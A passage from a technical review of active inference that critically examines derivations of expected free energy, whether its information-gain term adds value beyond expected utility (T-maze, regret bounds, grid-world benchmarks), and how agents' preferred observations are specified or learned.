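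The restriction can also impose a preference. Even a draughty burrow is warm 70 per cent of the time, so the animal in the burrow would have to prefer warmth to cold.

A designer can make an agent's preference over states as strong as they like, but even a very strong one looks mild when expressed as a preference over smells. Raising the preferred probability of safety from 0.99 to 0.9999 raises the surprisal of a predator's presence from 4.6 to 9.2 nats, but it raises the implied preferred probability of smelling nothing only from 0.892 to 0.8999.

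Champion and colleagues first described this result as a limit on what an agent could prefer in this setting. In a revised version, they say it applies when someone needs preferences over both observations and states. The difficulty is theoretical, because a proof about one form of the objective need not apply to a program that uses another.

They also found a stricter problem in some older derivations, which seem to assume that preferences change neither the probability of each observation given the state nor the probability of each state given the observation. By Bayes' rule, the preferred distribution over states, P̃(s), must then equal the predicted one, P(s). The agent would prefer exactly the states its model already predicts and would have nothing to change.

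### The derivation from physics

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* offers a different kind of support, based on the statistical physics of systems that persist. Champion and colleagues report that the forms of expected free energy agree in this setting, but only for systems in which random fluctuations are vanishingly small and the senses are almost free of noise. For a model with a finite number of states, this means that each state produces its own observation with certainty, which rules out a nose that is right 90 per cent of the time.

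Expected free energy is then the risk alone, and all the spread in the predicted observations counts as information gain. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity term is redundant for the idealised systems they describe. They keep it in applications so that an agent seeks situations where its observations are clear, and so behaves more like those systems. This may be a sensible way to design an agent, but it doesn't derive the ambiguity term from how a noisy system behaves.

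Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues rely on a related assumption when they show that expected free energy describes any "precise" agent, meaning one whose senses and actions are fully determined by the course of events outside it. Without that assumption, Bayes' rule gives

ln P(s | a) − ln P(s) = −ln P(a) + ln P(a | s)

where s is a course of events and a is an action. For a precise agent the last term is zero, so the actions with the lowest scores are the most probable. For other agents it can change the result. Suppose an animal twitches its left ear first nine times in ten and its right ear first otherwise, at random, and the choice leaves no trace outside the animal. Knowing the action then changes nothing about the probabilities of outside events, so the left-hand side averages zero for both actions, although one is nine times as common. A precise agent with the same habits would have scores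 of 0.105 and 2.303 nats.

Real animals have noisy senses and make choices that outside events don't fully determine. The physical derivations therefore cover an idealised case in which one can't tell a preference for information from a preference for varied outcomes.

### Priors that depend on the agent's own beliefs

A group at Eindhoven University of Technology kept the formula for variational free energy and changed the model. De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025) gave a first version of the theorem, which they described as conceptual, in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) restated the theorem and added grid-world experiments in a paper with the same title.

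They begin with preferences over states. If the agent's predictions match its model, minimising free energy with these preferences favours plans with low expected surprisal, as with the direct extension of Millidge and colleagues. They then multiply the model by what they call epistemic priors:

w(π) ∝ exp(H[Q(s|π)])

v(s) ∝ exp(−H[Q(o|s)])

The first prior makes a plan more probable if it leads to a wide spread of states. Because free energy contains the negative logarithm of each prior, this subtracts the entropy of the states from the expected surprisal, which gives the risk. The second prior makes a state less probable if its observations are noisy, which adds the ambiguity. The sum of risk and ambiguity is expected free energy. A third prior does the same for information about the model's parameters. The full objective also includes a complexity term, which penalises beliefs that depart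 from the model.

For example, suppose one plan leads to a single known state and another is equally likely to lead to either of two states. Their entropies are 0 and ln 2, so w gives them weights of 1 and 2. Before considering any preferences, the agent thinks itself twice as likely to follow the second plan as the first.

The derivation is mathematically valid, but the same method could produce almost any objective. For any cost c(π), a prior proportional to exp(−c(π)) adds the average cost to the free energy. For example, a prior that falls with information gain would produce an agent that avoids learning. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they "constructed" the priors so that expected free energy would result, rather than choosing them to encode intuitive preferences.

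These priors are also unusual because they depend on Q, the beliefs the agent is still working out. Ordinary priors are fixed before inference begins, but these change whenever the agent's beliefs change, so the agent has to find beliefs that are optimal under the priors those same beliefs produce. Nuijten and colleagues report that standard optimisation methods found such beliefs in their tests. But variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal under a given model, and if the model changes with the beliefs, the agent can lower its free energy by changing the model as well as by finding beliefs that fit it better.

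A similar difficulty affects the constant that makes w sum to one, the sum of exp(H[Q(s|π)]) over all plans. Nuijten and colleagues treat its logarithm as irrelevant to the minimum. That is correct if the agent's beliefs about states stay fixed while it compares plans, but the sum changes when those beliefs change. Leaving the constant out avoids this problem, but then w is not a probability distribution, because each weight is at least 1.

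Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, prove that the same objective can be written without epistemic priors, as ordinary variational free energy plus a set of entropy terms. One can therefore describe the agent as using either the standard objective with special priors or a modified objective with ordinary priors. They also show that a single prior can replace two of the three epistemic priors without changing the objective, which makes it hard to regard each one as a separate belief that an animal might hold.

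The construction is better described as a restatement than as a derivation. It can still be useful, because it lets engineers plan with the many existing methods for approximately minimising variational free energy. De Vries and colleagues also want an agent to be able to interrupt planning at any moment and still get a usable answer, which is easier when planning is part of inference than when it is a separate search. Turning utilities into a preference distribution has similar practical benefits, but nobody takes it as proof that an agent should maximise those utilities.

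Turning the restatement into a derivation would require a reason, independent of the result, for an agent to have these priors. The reductio argument doesn't supply one. It concerns which prior beliefs about plans are tenable, but its conclusion is only that the agent must expect to minimise free energy, and the direct extension of free energy includes no reward for information. Another possible reason is that natural selection favoured curious animals because what they learned helped them survive. That would be a good reason to expect such priors in animals, but it would justify the information term by its benefits, as engineers justify an exploration bonus.

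## What the information term adds beyond expected utility

Proponents of active inference usually credit its practical advantage to information gain, not to the surprisal term. For example, Sajid and colleagues ran simulations in which an agent that maximised expected utility neglected useful information. But a utility maximiser can also value information, because information can lead to reward. The information term therefore has a demonstrated advantage only if it improves on an agent that already values information in this way.

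### The cue in the T-maze

A mouse starts at the centre of a T-shaped maze. There is cheese in the left or the right arm, with equal probability, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse can move twice, but it can't leave the left or right arm after entering it. Its best course is to visit the cue and then go to the arm with the cheese.

Sajid and colleagues gave finding the cheese a utility of 6, choosing the wrong arm −6, and everything else 0. An arm delivered the expected result 98 per cent of the time. They simulated three agents for 50 trials each. The agent that minimised expected free energy always visited the cue and then went for the cheese. The agent that maximised only information gain visited the cue and then had no reason to go to either arm. The agent that maximised expected utility was as likely to stay at the centre as to visit the cue. Sajid and colleagues write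 that this is because it "does not care about the information inferred". When it did visit the cue, it went on to the correct arm.

This agent chose among ten fixed plans, such as "cue, then left" and "cue, then right". Because the plans are fixed, those that end in an arm end in the wrong one half the time, even if they visit the cue first. The others never reach an arm, so all ten plans have an expected utility of zero. Four plans start by staying at the centre, four start by visiting the cue, and only one goes straight to each arm. If the agent adds up the probabilities of plans with the same first move, that would explain why it divided its choices between the centre and the cue and never went straight to an arm.

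Kuhn replies that a utility maximiser would not be indifferent. With a reward of 1 for the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one, guessing is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while visiting the cue and then going where it points is worth 1. With the simulation's utilities and 98 per cent reliability, guessing is still worth 0 and visiting the cue first is worth 5.76. Kuhn evaluates a policy, since the second move depends on the cue, and the ten plans did not include it.

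With the information term, an agent with fixed plans goes to the cue first, but the margin is small. The cue provides ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information about where the cheese is. Entering an arm also shows where the cheese is, with 98 per cent reliability, and so provides 0.595 nats. The difference on the first move is 0.098 nats, although the cue is worth 5.76 units of utility to a mouse that will act on it.

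*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* uses another version, in which the mouse can leave an arm and correct its mistake. With rewards of 1 and −1 again, a correct guess gives 1 in each of the two steps, for a total of 2. A wrong guess gives −1 and then 1, for a total of 0. Guessing is therefore worth 1 on average. Visiting the cue is also worth 1, because it gives 0 and then a certain 1. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent between the two, but Kuhn points out that a risk-averse agent prefers the cue: if utility is the square root of total reward, guessing is worth 0.5 × √2 = 0.71 and the cue is worth 1.

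Kuhn's risk-averse agent acts from caution rather than curiosity, since it would accept an uninformative option with a guaranteed payoff of 1 just as readily. The risk-neutral agent is indifferent because entering an arm is now as good a way of finding the cheese as visiting the cue. If the arms are fully reliable, both moves bring 0.693 nats of information, so the information term doesn't break the tie. An active inference agent would prefer the cue here only for another reason, such as noise in the arms or unequal preferences.

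### Planning with future observations in view

In the original maze, the dispute comes down to whether the utility maximiser takes its future observations into account. Combining that choice with the choice of objective gives four agents, with these first moves:

| | Reward only | Reward plus information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Compares fixed plans | Indifferent between centre and cue | Visits the cue |
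| Anticipates its future observations | Visits the cue | Visits the cue |

Sajid and colleagues compared the two agents in the top row. They left out Kuhn's utility maximiser, at the bottom left, which anticipates its future beliefs but has no information term. Friston and colleagues also left it out of the T-maze runs with which they introduced sophisticated inference, which adds this anticipation. They ran agents with the information term both with and without anticipation, but their only agent without the information term also lacked anticipation. Its failures could therefore come from lacking either one.

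*Active Inference* (2026), a study of how to measure agency in AI systems, limits planning to one step so that the agent "cannot simply look two steps ahead". According to the paper, the cue still attracts an active inference agent because it provides one bit of information. The restriction is reasonable for the study's purpose, which is to distinguish agents that seek information for its own sake from agents that don't. By imposing it, the study also acknowledges that looking further ahead could give a reward maximiser a reason to visit the cue.

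Wei analyses that reason using a definition from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, who in 1966 defined the value of information as the reward a decision maker would give up to resolve their uncertainty. For a single observation o before a single decision a, the value is

value of observing = Σ P(o) maxₐ E[R | a, o] − maxₐ E[R | a]

The agent chooses after seeing o in the first term and before seeing it in the second. The difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore o.

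Information gain can be positive when this value is zero. Suppose the cue in the T-maze is right only three times in four. It then provides 0.131 nats of information, and following it gives an expected reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If guessing is the only alternative, the cue is worth 0.5. If the mouse could instead take an exit with a certain reward of 0.6, it would do so whatever the cue showed. Seeing the cue once would then be worth nothing, but the information gain would still be 0.131 nats.

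Over many steps, the agent that makes the best use of observations is Bayes-optimal. It treats its own belief b as the state of the problem, and solves

V(b) = maxₐ { R(b, a) + δ Σ P(o | b, a) V(b_o) }

Here R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, δ is the discount factor, and b_o is the belief the agent would hold after taking action a and observing o. As in the example of sniffing before plugging a hole, the formula needs no separate reward for information.

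In their 2025 note, Friston and colleagues say that information-seeking actions "cannot be cast as optimising a (value) function of states". This is true of functions of states alone, since the cue is worth visiting only if the mouse doesn't know where the cheese is. But V is a function of beliefs, and the agent can calculate it from ordinary rewards.

### Wei's regret bounds

Wei compares the Bayes-optimal agent with a naive planner, which plans as if it would never observe anything again:

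V_naive(b) = maxₐ { R(b, a) + δ V_naive(b′) }

The belief b′ is the agent's prediction of the next state before any observation. The naive planner observes the results of its actions and updates its beliefs, but its plans don't include these future updates. A standard active inference agent makes the same predictions but adds information gain to its reward. Wei concludes that expected free energy approximates Bayes-optimal behaviour, and that the information gain term partly makes up for the observations left out of planning.

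There is a reason to expect this to work. Let R_max be the largest reward in absolute size. Wei proves that letting the naive planner see the next observation raises its expected future value by at most

R_max √(2 × information gain) / (1 − δ)

An observation that brings no information is therefore worth nothing, and one that brings little can only be worth a limited amount. But gaining information doesn't guarantee that the observation is worth anything, as the example of the mouse with the exit shows.

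The main theorem concerns regret, the total discounted reward that an agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal agent. Let J be the expected total reward of each agent. Then

J_Bayes − J_naive ≤ ε / (1 − δ) + (C + 1) δ R_max I / (1 − δ)²

J_Bayes − J_EFE ≤ ε / (1 − δ) + (C + 1) δ R_max I / (1 − δ)² − (C + 1) I / (1 − δ)

I is the average information gain per step when the Bayes-optimal agent acts. ε is how much worse the Bayes-optimal agent's actions are, by the naive planner's calculations, than the actions that planner ranks highest. C limits how much the agents' experiences can differ, so that neither planner encounters any combination of belief and action more than C times as often as the Bayes-optimal agent does.

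Both limits on regret grow with the information available and with the square of the effective planning horizon, 1 / (1 − δ). The active inference agent's limit is lower, but the difference grows only in proportion to the horizon.

The theorem compares upper bounds on regret, so the agent with the lower bound may still have the higher regret. The bounds are also very loose, and Wei describes them as conservative. With δ = 0.9, R_max = 5, C = 1 and I = 2, and leaving out ε, the bound is 1,800 for the naive planner and 1,760 for the active inference agent. Wei's rewards are logarithms of preferred probabilities, so here they lie between −5 and 0, and the discounted total lies between −50 and 0. No agent's regret could therefore exceed 50.

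The proof also assumes, mainly for mathematical convenience, that both planners and the Bayes-optimal agent gain at least 2 nats of information at every step. The value of an observation depends on √(2x), where x is the information gain. The bonus is x, which is at least as large as √(2x) only when x is at least 2. An agent can't gain more information about a hidden state than it lacks, which is at most ln N for N possible states. Since ln 7 is 1.95 and ln 8 is 2.08, the assumption requires at least eight hidden states. It also requires at least eight possible observations and a world that creates new uncertainty as fast as the agent resolves it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the T-maze, which has one binary question that the cue settles permanently. Wei notes that in many problems the value of information drops to zero after a few steps, and that the three agents then differ very little.

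The theorem makes two further assumptions that together largely exclude cases where the bonus makes the agent's choices worse. The first is that preferences are strong enough that, on average along the Bayes-optimal agent's path, the reward gained from an observation outweighs the reduction in what is left to learn. The second is that the active inference agent's version of ε is no larger than the naive planner's. The theorem is therefore better read as an explanation of how the bonus can help than as evidence that it usually does.

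### When the bonus distracts

Suppose the T-maze also has a notice board, which shows one of eight equally likely messages that have nothing to do with the cheese. Reading it gives the mouse ln 8, or about 2.08, nats of information. The mouse still has only two moves, and the rewards are 1 and −1. A Bayes-optimal mouse ignores the board because the messages don't help it find the cheese.

A sophisticated active inference agent's choice depends on the preference precision λ. Visiting the cue and then the cheese scores λ + 0.693, counting both reward and information. Reading the board and then guessing an arm scores 2.08 + 0.693, because the guess has an average reward of zero but reveals where the cheese is. The agent therefore chooses the cue and then the cheese only if λ is above 2.08. At the utilities of 6 and −6 that Sajid and colleagues used, the board would need more than 300 equally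 likely messages for the agent to choose it instead.

Raising λ doesn't help an agent that compares fixed plans. All its plans have an expected utility of zero, so they stay tied for any λ, and the agent chooses by information alone. If it scores each step separately, as standard programs do, it reads the board first for every λ. The information bonus can substitute for anticipating observations when the most informative option is also the most useful, as in the original maze, but the bonus doesn't depend on whether the information is useful.

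The information bonus is less necessary in sophisticated inference, where the agent already anticipates its observations. Wei points out that such an agent would be Bayes-optimal if it considered reward alone, and that adding the information term makes it depart from Bayes-optimal behavior. A large enough λ again makes this distraction negligible. The T-maze runs by Friston and colleagues may have shown a mild form of it. Over repeated trials, the unsophisticated agent underestimated how informative the cue was. It stopped seeking information a few trials before the sophisticated agent did, and in this respect performed better.

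The required size of λ depends on the task, but Cooper and Velasquez (2026) argue in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* that active inference removes the need to tune it. A ρ-POMDP is a POMDP that also rewards the agent for properties of its beliefs, such as certainty. Cooper and Velasquez prove that, for tasks in which an agent gathers observations and then commits to a decision, minimising expected free energy is the same as solving a ρ-POMDP with information gain as the extra reward. They set the weight on information to 1 because both parts of expected free energy are in nats.

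This fixes the weight only after someone has chosen the units of reward. Cooper and Velasquez use the rewards directly, so one unit of reward always offsets one nat, and the choice of unit plays the role of λ. Suppose a test is right three times in four and taking it reduces the reward by 0.6, while a correct decision adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1. Without the test, the agent's expected reward is 0. With it, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, but the information bonus of 0.131 makes the total positive, so the agent takes the test. If we express the same rewards in units a tenth as large, the expected reward with the test becomes −1 while the bonus stays at 0.131, so the agent declines the test.

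The weight on the information bonus hardly matters when a wrong decision is bad enough. If a wrong decision in this example lost 5 instead of 1, the test would raise the expected reward by 0.9 even after subtracting the penalty for taking it, so an agent with no bonus would take it too. When a mistake loses as much as a success gains, the bonus is more likely to make the agent gather information it doesn't need. The agent did explore too much in one of their environments with equal stakes. They list the weight that earned the most reward for five environments, and it was 1 in two of them and 0.5 in the other three.

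### Experiments in grid worlds

The largest reported gains from the information term are in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026), which tested planners on three small grids whose layout or contents were unknown. All the planners used message passing, in which each part of the model repeatedly passes a summary of its probability estimates to the parts connected to it. The most relevant comparison is between a planner that minimised only expected surprisal and one that used the full objective.

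In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a slippery 4 × 4 grid with two hidden holes. Its sensors are less reliable for distant cells, but a scan makes them almost perfect for the rest of the episode. In RockSample, the agent can check three rocks from a distance before deciding which to collect. It gets a reward of 2 for each good rock, a penalty of 3 for each bad one, and a reward of 1 for leaving. In Wumpus World, it must find gold while avoiding four pits and a monster, using noisy signs of nearby danger. A scan makes these signs less noisy, but only for one step. Each planner played 1,000 episodes of each game.

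| | Expected surprisal only | Full expected free energy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, episodes won | 54.5% | 95.9% |
| RockSample, average reward | 1.00 | 4.01 |
| Wumpus World, episodes won | 5.5% | 40.7% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, but they don't all come from information. An intermediate version, which added the entropy of predicted states but no terms for observations, won 24.0 per cent of the Wumpus World episodes. About half of the gain in that game therefore came from favouring a spread of future states. The intermediate version gained nothing in the other two games.

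An older planner by the same group responded to ambiguity but not to information about the unknown layout. It won 95.6 per cent of the Frozen Lake episodes, where a scan makes all later observations clearer. It earned only 1.00 in RockSample and won 5.0 per cent of the Wumpus World episodes. In those two games, a check or a scan improves a single observation, so its only benefit is what the agent learns from it.

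RockSample shows most clearly what the surprisal-only planner lacks. Half the rocks are good, so collecting an unchecked rock is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 on average. The planner therefore walked straight to the exit every time. Nuijten and colleagues explain that a check has no value without the information term, but it does have value for a reward maximiser that expects to use the result. Checks are perfectly reliable at zero distance, so the agent can stand on a rock, check it and collect it only if it is good. This adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 per rock on average, for a total of 4 with three rocks and the exit.

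The surprisal-only planner missed this because all the planners kept their beliefs about the unknown contents fixed while planning. Like the utility maximiser in the T-maze simulation, it could learn from observations it had already made, but could not plan actions in order to learn.

Nuijten and colleagues did not include a Bayes-optimal planner. Given the same model and goal, no agent can do better on average than such a planner, so the comparison could only show how far the active inference agent falls short of it. In RockSample, the shortfall is almost zero, since the agent averaged 4.01 and even an agent with perfect knowledge could expect at most 4, with the extra 0.01 due to chance. In Frozen Lake, the shortfall is at most about 4 percentage points. In Wumpus World, the best possible result could be anywhere from about 41 per cent upwards, so we can't tell whether the full objective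 is nearly optimal or only better than a weak alternative.

### Comparisons with stronger planners

Cooper and Velasquez come closer to making the missing comparison. Their reward-only planner anticipates its observations and looks as many steps ahead as the agent with the bonus. On an 8 × 8 version of Tileworld, another grid task, the agent with the bonus succeeded 66.5 per cent of the time and the reward-only planner 2.5 per cent. On a larger RockSample problem, with a 7 × 7 grid and eight rocks, the bonus raised the average reward by 7.82.

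These reward-only planners are still not Bayes-optimal, because they plan only a few steps ahead. In the example of the mouse with the exit, a cue that is right three times in four is worth nothing if the mouse can consult only one. Two independent cues agree with probability 0.625, and when they do, the mouse can be 90 per cent sure which arm has the cheese. Going to that arm is worth 0.8, compared with 0.6 for leaving. Consulting both cues, following them if they agree and leaving otherwise is therefore worth 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.725, which is more than leaving at once. A reward maximiser that plans for only one cue calculates no benefit from consulting it. An information bonus can lead it to consult the first cue, so the bonus can make up for a short horizon as well as for ignoring future observations.

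Cooper and Velasquez also tested POMCP, an established planner that estimates the value of actions by simulating many random futures. They report that calculating information gain directly worked better than leaving exploration to the simulations. They cite an earlier system by Maisto and colleagues, which combined active inference with a similar search method and achieved state-of-the-art results on RockSample. Such results are better evidence of practical usefulness than outperforming a planner that can't anticipate learning.

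Waldeck (2026), in *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, extended the Eindhoven group's method to agents that have to learn how their sensors work or what their actions do. In one maze, a short route passes through fog, where the agent easily loses track of its position, and a longer route avoids the fog. An agent learning how its sensors worked reached the goal in 95.8 of 100 episodes with the full objective, and in 81.4 with a planner that considered only preferences.

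In the other maze, the agent can take a gamble that succeeds half the time or a safe detour through unfamiliar doors. The full agent took the detour from the first episode and reached the goal in all 300. The preference-only planner gambled every time and succeeded 146 times. When Waldeck gave both agents the rules for the doors, both took the detour in every episode, so the whole difference came from learning.

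The preference-only planner acted rationally within a single episode. Before learning anything about the doors, it gave the detour a 26.5 per cent chance of success, lower than the gamble's. The benefit of trying the detour comes in later episodes, which the planner didn't consider. A Bayes-optimal agent planning for all 300 episodes would weigh the risk of a few early failures against a gain of up to half a goal in each later episode.

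Waldeck also states that the information term helps only when the agent can survive exploring, the unknown region is small enough to finish exploring, and what the agent learns changes its route. Dropping part of the term can be worse than dropping all of it. An agent that avoided ambiguity but received no reward for learning never reached the goal in 500 episodes of the fog maze. Every unvisited cell seemed as ambiguous as possible, so the agent stayed by the start and bumped into a wall.

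All of Waldeck's planners belong to the same family, and neither Waldeck nor Nuijten and colleagues included an outside reinforcement learning agent. Wei mentions some natural candidates, which are trained on reward across many related tasks and learn to explore in a structured way without a bonus. Testing them on the same grids would show whether the information term adds anything that training for reward can't provide.

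Even if it doesn't, the bonus may be worth having because exact planning takes so much computation. Four actions and ten steps allow about a million fixed plans, but exact planning also has to consider the observations that could follow each action. If each action can lead to any of seven observations, as in the T-maze model, there are 28¹⁰, or about 300 trillion, possible sequences of actions and observations. Engineers have long used shortcuts to avoid this calculation. Wei describes a robot navigation method from 1996 that switches between pursuing the goal and reducing uncertainty, depending on how uncertain the robot is.

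Another alternative, information-directed sampling, avoids the problem of units. It chooses the action with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gain. Changing the units of reward multiplies every ratio by the same factor, so the choice stays the same. Cooper and Velasquez consider it an informative comparison for their fixed weight, but they did not test it.

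## Where the preferred observations come from

An agent needs a preference distribution before it can use surprisal to choose between plans, and the formula for expected free energy doesn't supply one. In the argument from survival, evolution gives animals their preferences, but someone who builds an artificial agent has to find another source. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* lists several ways to find one but describes the problem as unresolved for many practical applications. Proponents often present active inference as a way to do without reward functions. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the source of the preferences makes a reward function unnecessary or only supplies one in another form.

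### Writing the preferences by hand

In the simplest method, the designer writes down the probabilities. Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of doing so. Their agents started in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. They could see which cell they were in but had to learn where each action led. Each agent compared 256 four-action plans, only six of which reached the goal.

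A "hard" goal put nearly all the preferred probability on one cell, while a "soft" goal spread it according to distance from that cell. Some agents had a single preference distribution for the whole episode, and others had a different one for each step, which gave them intermediate targets along a route. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

With hard goals and intermediate targets, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth on. Agents with soft goals and intermediate targets took longer, and some still failed occasionally late in training. Without intermediate targets, success dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered to at least 60 per cent in most episodes. Soft goals did slightly better than hard ones here.

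The agents with intermediate targets were the most successful, but they learned less about the grid. They settled on one route, while the agents without these targets eventually found all six. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this wider knowledge might help if something blocked a path, but they didn't test it. The designer also had to know a route before setting the intermediate targets, so the targets contained much of the solution.

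Without intermediate targets, the agents came to rate some plans that missed the goal above plans that reached it. This can happen, for example, if a hard goal gives the corner a probability of 0.992 and each of the other eight cells 0.001. A plan that the agent knows will reach the corner on the fourth step spends three steps in other cells, each with a surprisal of 6.9 nats, so its total risk is 20.7 nats. If the agent has no idea where a second plan leads, it spreads its prediction evenly over the nine cells. Each step then has an expected surprisal of 6.1 nats, but subtracting the entropy of the prediction, 2.2 nats, leaves a risk of 3.9 nats. The total over four steps is 15.8 nats, so the second plan looks better. Expected surprisal alone would rank the plans correctly, with 20.7 nats for the first and 24.6 for the second.

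Torresan and colleagues point out that this effect gives the agent an extra reason to explore. Their agents usually reached the goal anyway, because they summed the probabilities of all plans that began with the same action, and the six good plans kept enough probability.

They conclude that specifying the preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". A hard goal is like a reward that the agent receives only at the end, a soft goal is like a reward that grows as the agent gets closer, and intermediate targets are like the extra rewards that engineers add to guide learning.

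### How small probabilities set the stakes

A designer who sets the probabilities directly may focus on the goal, but the small probabilities left for unwanted outcomes determine how hard the agent tries to avoid them. In the table, two outcomes are equally bad and the goal gets the remaining probability. The last column gives the largest extra chance of failure the agent would accept to gain 0.693 nats of information, by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

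| Preferred probability of each bad outcome | Surprisal above that of the goal (nats) | Extra chance of failure accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 10% |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 5% |
| 0 | Infinite | None |

The stakes double from the first row to the second, although the preferred probability of the goal is close to 1 in both (0.998 and 0.999998).

It is also hard to express that one outcome is much worse than another. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot thinks a collision is far worse than a late delivery, and so gives lateness a preferred probability of 0.001 and a collision one in a million. Lateness then has 6.9 nats more surprisal than a prompt delivery, and a collision has 13.8 nats more, so the robot treats a collision as only twice as bad as being late. If it minimises expected surprisal, it would choose an almost 50 per cent chance of a collision and otherwise a prompt delivery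 over certain lateness.

To make a collision a thousand times as bad as lateness, the designer would have to lower its preferred probability to about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The designer could instead raise the preferred probability of lateness. Probabilities of 0.5025 for a prompt delivery, 0.4975 for a late one and 0.00002 for a collision give the right ratio, but nobody would arrive at these figures by asking how often the robot should be late. Choosing utilities and converting them to probabilities is easier, but it means writing a reward function first.

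### Treating reward as an observation

Many programs take their preferences from an existing reward function. The agent receives the reward as an observation, alongside others such as a camera image, and the designer gives high rewards a high preferred probability. The agent then learns to predict rewards as it would any other observation. In the discrete version that Da Costa and colleagues describe, it counts how often each observation accompanies each state, and so learns which states bring the observations it prefers. If it misjudges which state it is in, it adds to the wrong count. The agent learns where to find reward, but its preference for reward comes from the designer.

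A recent example is the benchmark in *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026), which resembles the video game Pong. A ball falls from the top of the screen, and the agent moves a bat sideways to meet it. Kaul and colleagues describe preferences in active inference as priors over observations "rather than an externally specified reward". However, one of their agent's four observations is a collision signal, which the program calculates from how closely the bat and ball overlap. The agent's preference is a bell curve over this signal, centred on 1. The researchers count a trial as a success if the same signal rises above 0.4.

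In the main experiments, the agent knows how the ball and bat move, so it scores plans by expected surprisal alone, without information gain. Its preferences over the collision signal c form a bell curve centred on 1, which makes surprisal a constant plus a multiple of (1 − c)². The agent therefore behaves exactly like one that receives a reward of −(1 − c)². The signal stays below 0.5 even at perfect contact, so the observation the agent most prefers never occurs, and it serves as a target rather than something the agent could reasonably expect.

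The shape of the curve also affects how the agent treats risk. Suppose one plan is certain to produce a signal of 0.2 (a miss), and another is equally likely to produce 0.42 (a catch) or 0. The average squared distances from 1 are 0.64 and 0.67, so in a one-step choice the agent would take the certain miss. An exponential preference, with P̃(c) ∝ exp(λc), would favour the second plan because its average signal is higher.

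Kaul and colleagues compared their agent with a program that calculates where the ball will land and moves the bat there. The agent did better in harder and noisier games if it considered enough plans and looked far enough ahead. This is evidence that the agent plans well under uncertainty. Testing whether it helps to write the goal as a preference would require comparing the agent with a planner that maximised the collision signal directly.

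Deriving preferred observations from a reward function also requires that one exists. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* notes that rewards are not naturally available, and that the method works well only in carefully engineered environments.

### Learning preferences from experts

Shin and colleagues let the agent learn its preferences by watching an expert. They trained a neural network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert play to predict what the expert would see next. The agent then used this prediction as its preference distribution while it learned to act by Q-learning.

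Preferences learned in this way depend on the agent's situation. In the mountain-car problem, a fixed preference for being near the goal penalises backing up the opposite slope, while a learned preference favours backing up when the expert would do so. Shin and colleagues report that learned preferences worked better than fixed ones, with the largest difference in the mountain-car problem. The information term made no significant difference.

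Shin and colleagues also compared their method with two established ways of learning from experts. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, needed many more episodes and did worse. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions, did about as well as their method on the mountain car task and better at balancing a pole on a cart. All the tasks were simple, and they found training was unstable.

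The experts in these experiments were programs from a public collection of reinforcement learning agents. They had learned to play from ordinary reward functions, so the new agents received the reward indirectly, through the experts' play. Human demonstrations would avoid this, but the agent would then get its goals from the people demonstrating.

An expert's usual observations can also differ from the ones it wants. Suppose an expert wisely takes a bet that costs 1 and pays 100 one time in ten. An agent that learned its preferences from the expert's results would give losing a probability of 0.9 and winning 0.1. If it minimised expected surprisal, it would throw the stake away, because that has an expected surprisal of 0.105 nats and taking the bet has 0.325. An agent that minimised divergence from the expert's results would correctly take the bet, because its own results would then have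 exactly the same distribution. Matching a distribution is therefore a better objective than minimising surprisal when the distribution records what a skilled agent experiences, including luck.

### Learning preferences from the agent's own experience

An agent can also form preferences without an expert. *Active Inference*, a 2019 comparison with reinforcement learning, describes an agent that starts with equal preferences for all outcomes and updates them by counting what it observes. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to agents that learn from images and called their method Pepper.

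The agent first learns a model of its surroundings, and the researchers then freeze the model. In each later episode, the agent chooses actions by expected free energy under its current preferences. When the episode ends, it adds to the count of each state it has visited, and these counts determine its new preferences. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for each of three sights, and then sees a wall 20 times, a red tile 5 times and a green tile 5 times. The preferred probabilities become 21/33, 6/33 and 6/33, and the wall has 1.25 nats less surprisal than either tile. The agent will tend to look at the wall more often, which raises the wall's count further.

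Sajid and colleagues tested this in the FrozenLake grid world with its usual rewards removed. When the map stayed the same, agents that learned preferences over states kept to a small area and grew more confident that they preferred that area. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored most widely, because they kept encountering new states. When it changed at every step, they returned to habit and went straight to one of two favoured places. Agents that learned preferences over reward signals mostly came to prefer neutral tiles, which covered much of the map.

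In a three-dimensional room, the agents came to strongly prefer looking at the grey walls. Those that started beside a wall stayed there. This is a version of the dark room problem in which the agents learned the preference instead of starting with it.

This method removes the reward function, but the designer also loses control over what the agent pursues. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against using the method where control matters, as in autonomous vehicles. Counting also doesn't protect the agent from bad habits, since an agent that kept falling into holes would come to prefer them.

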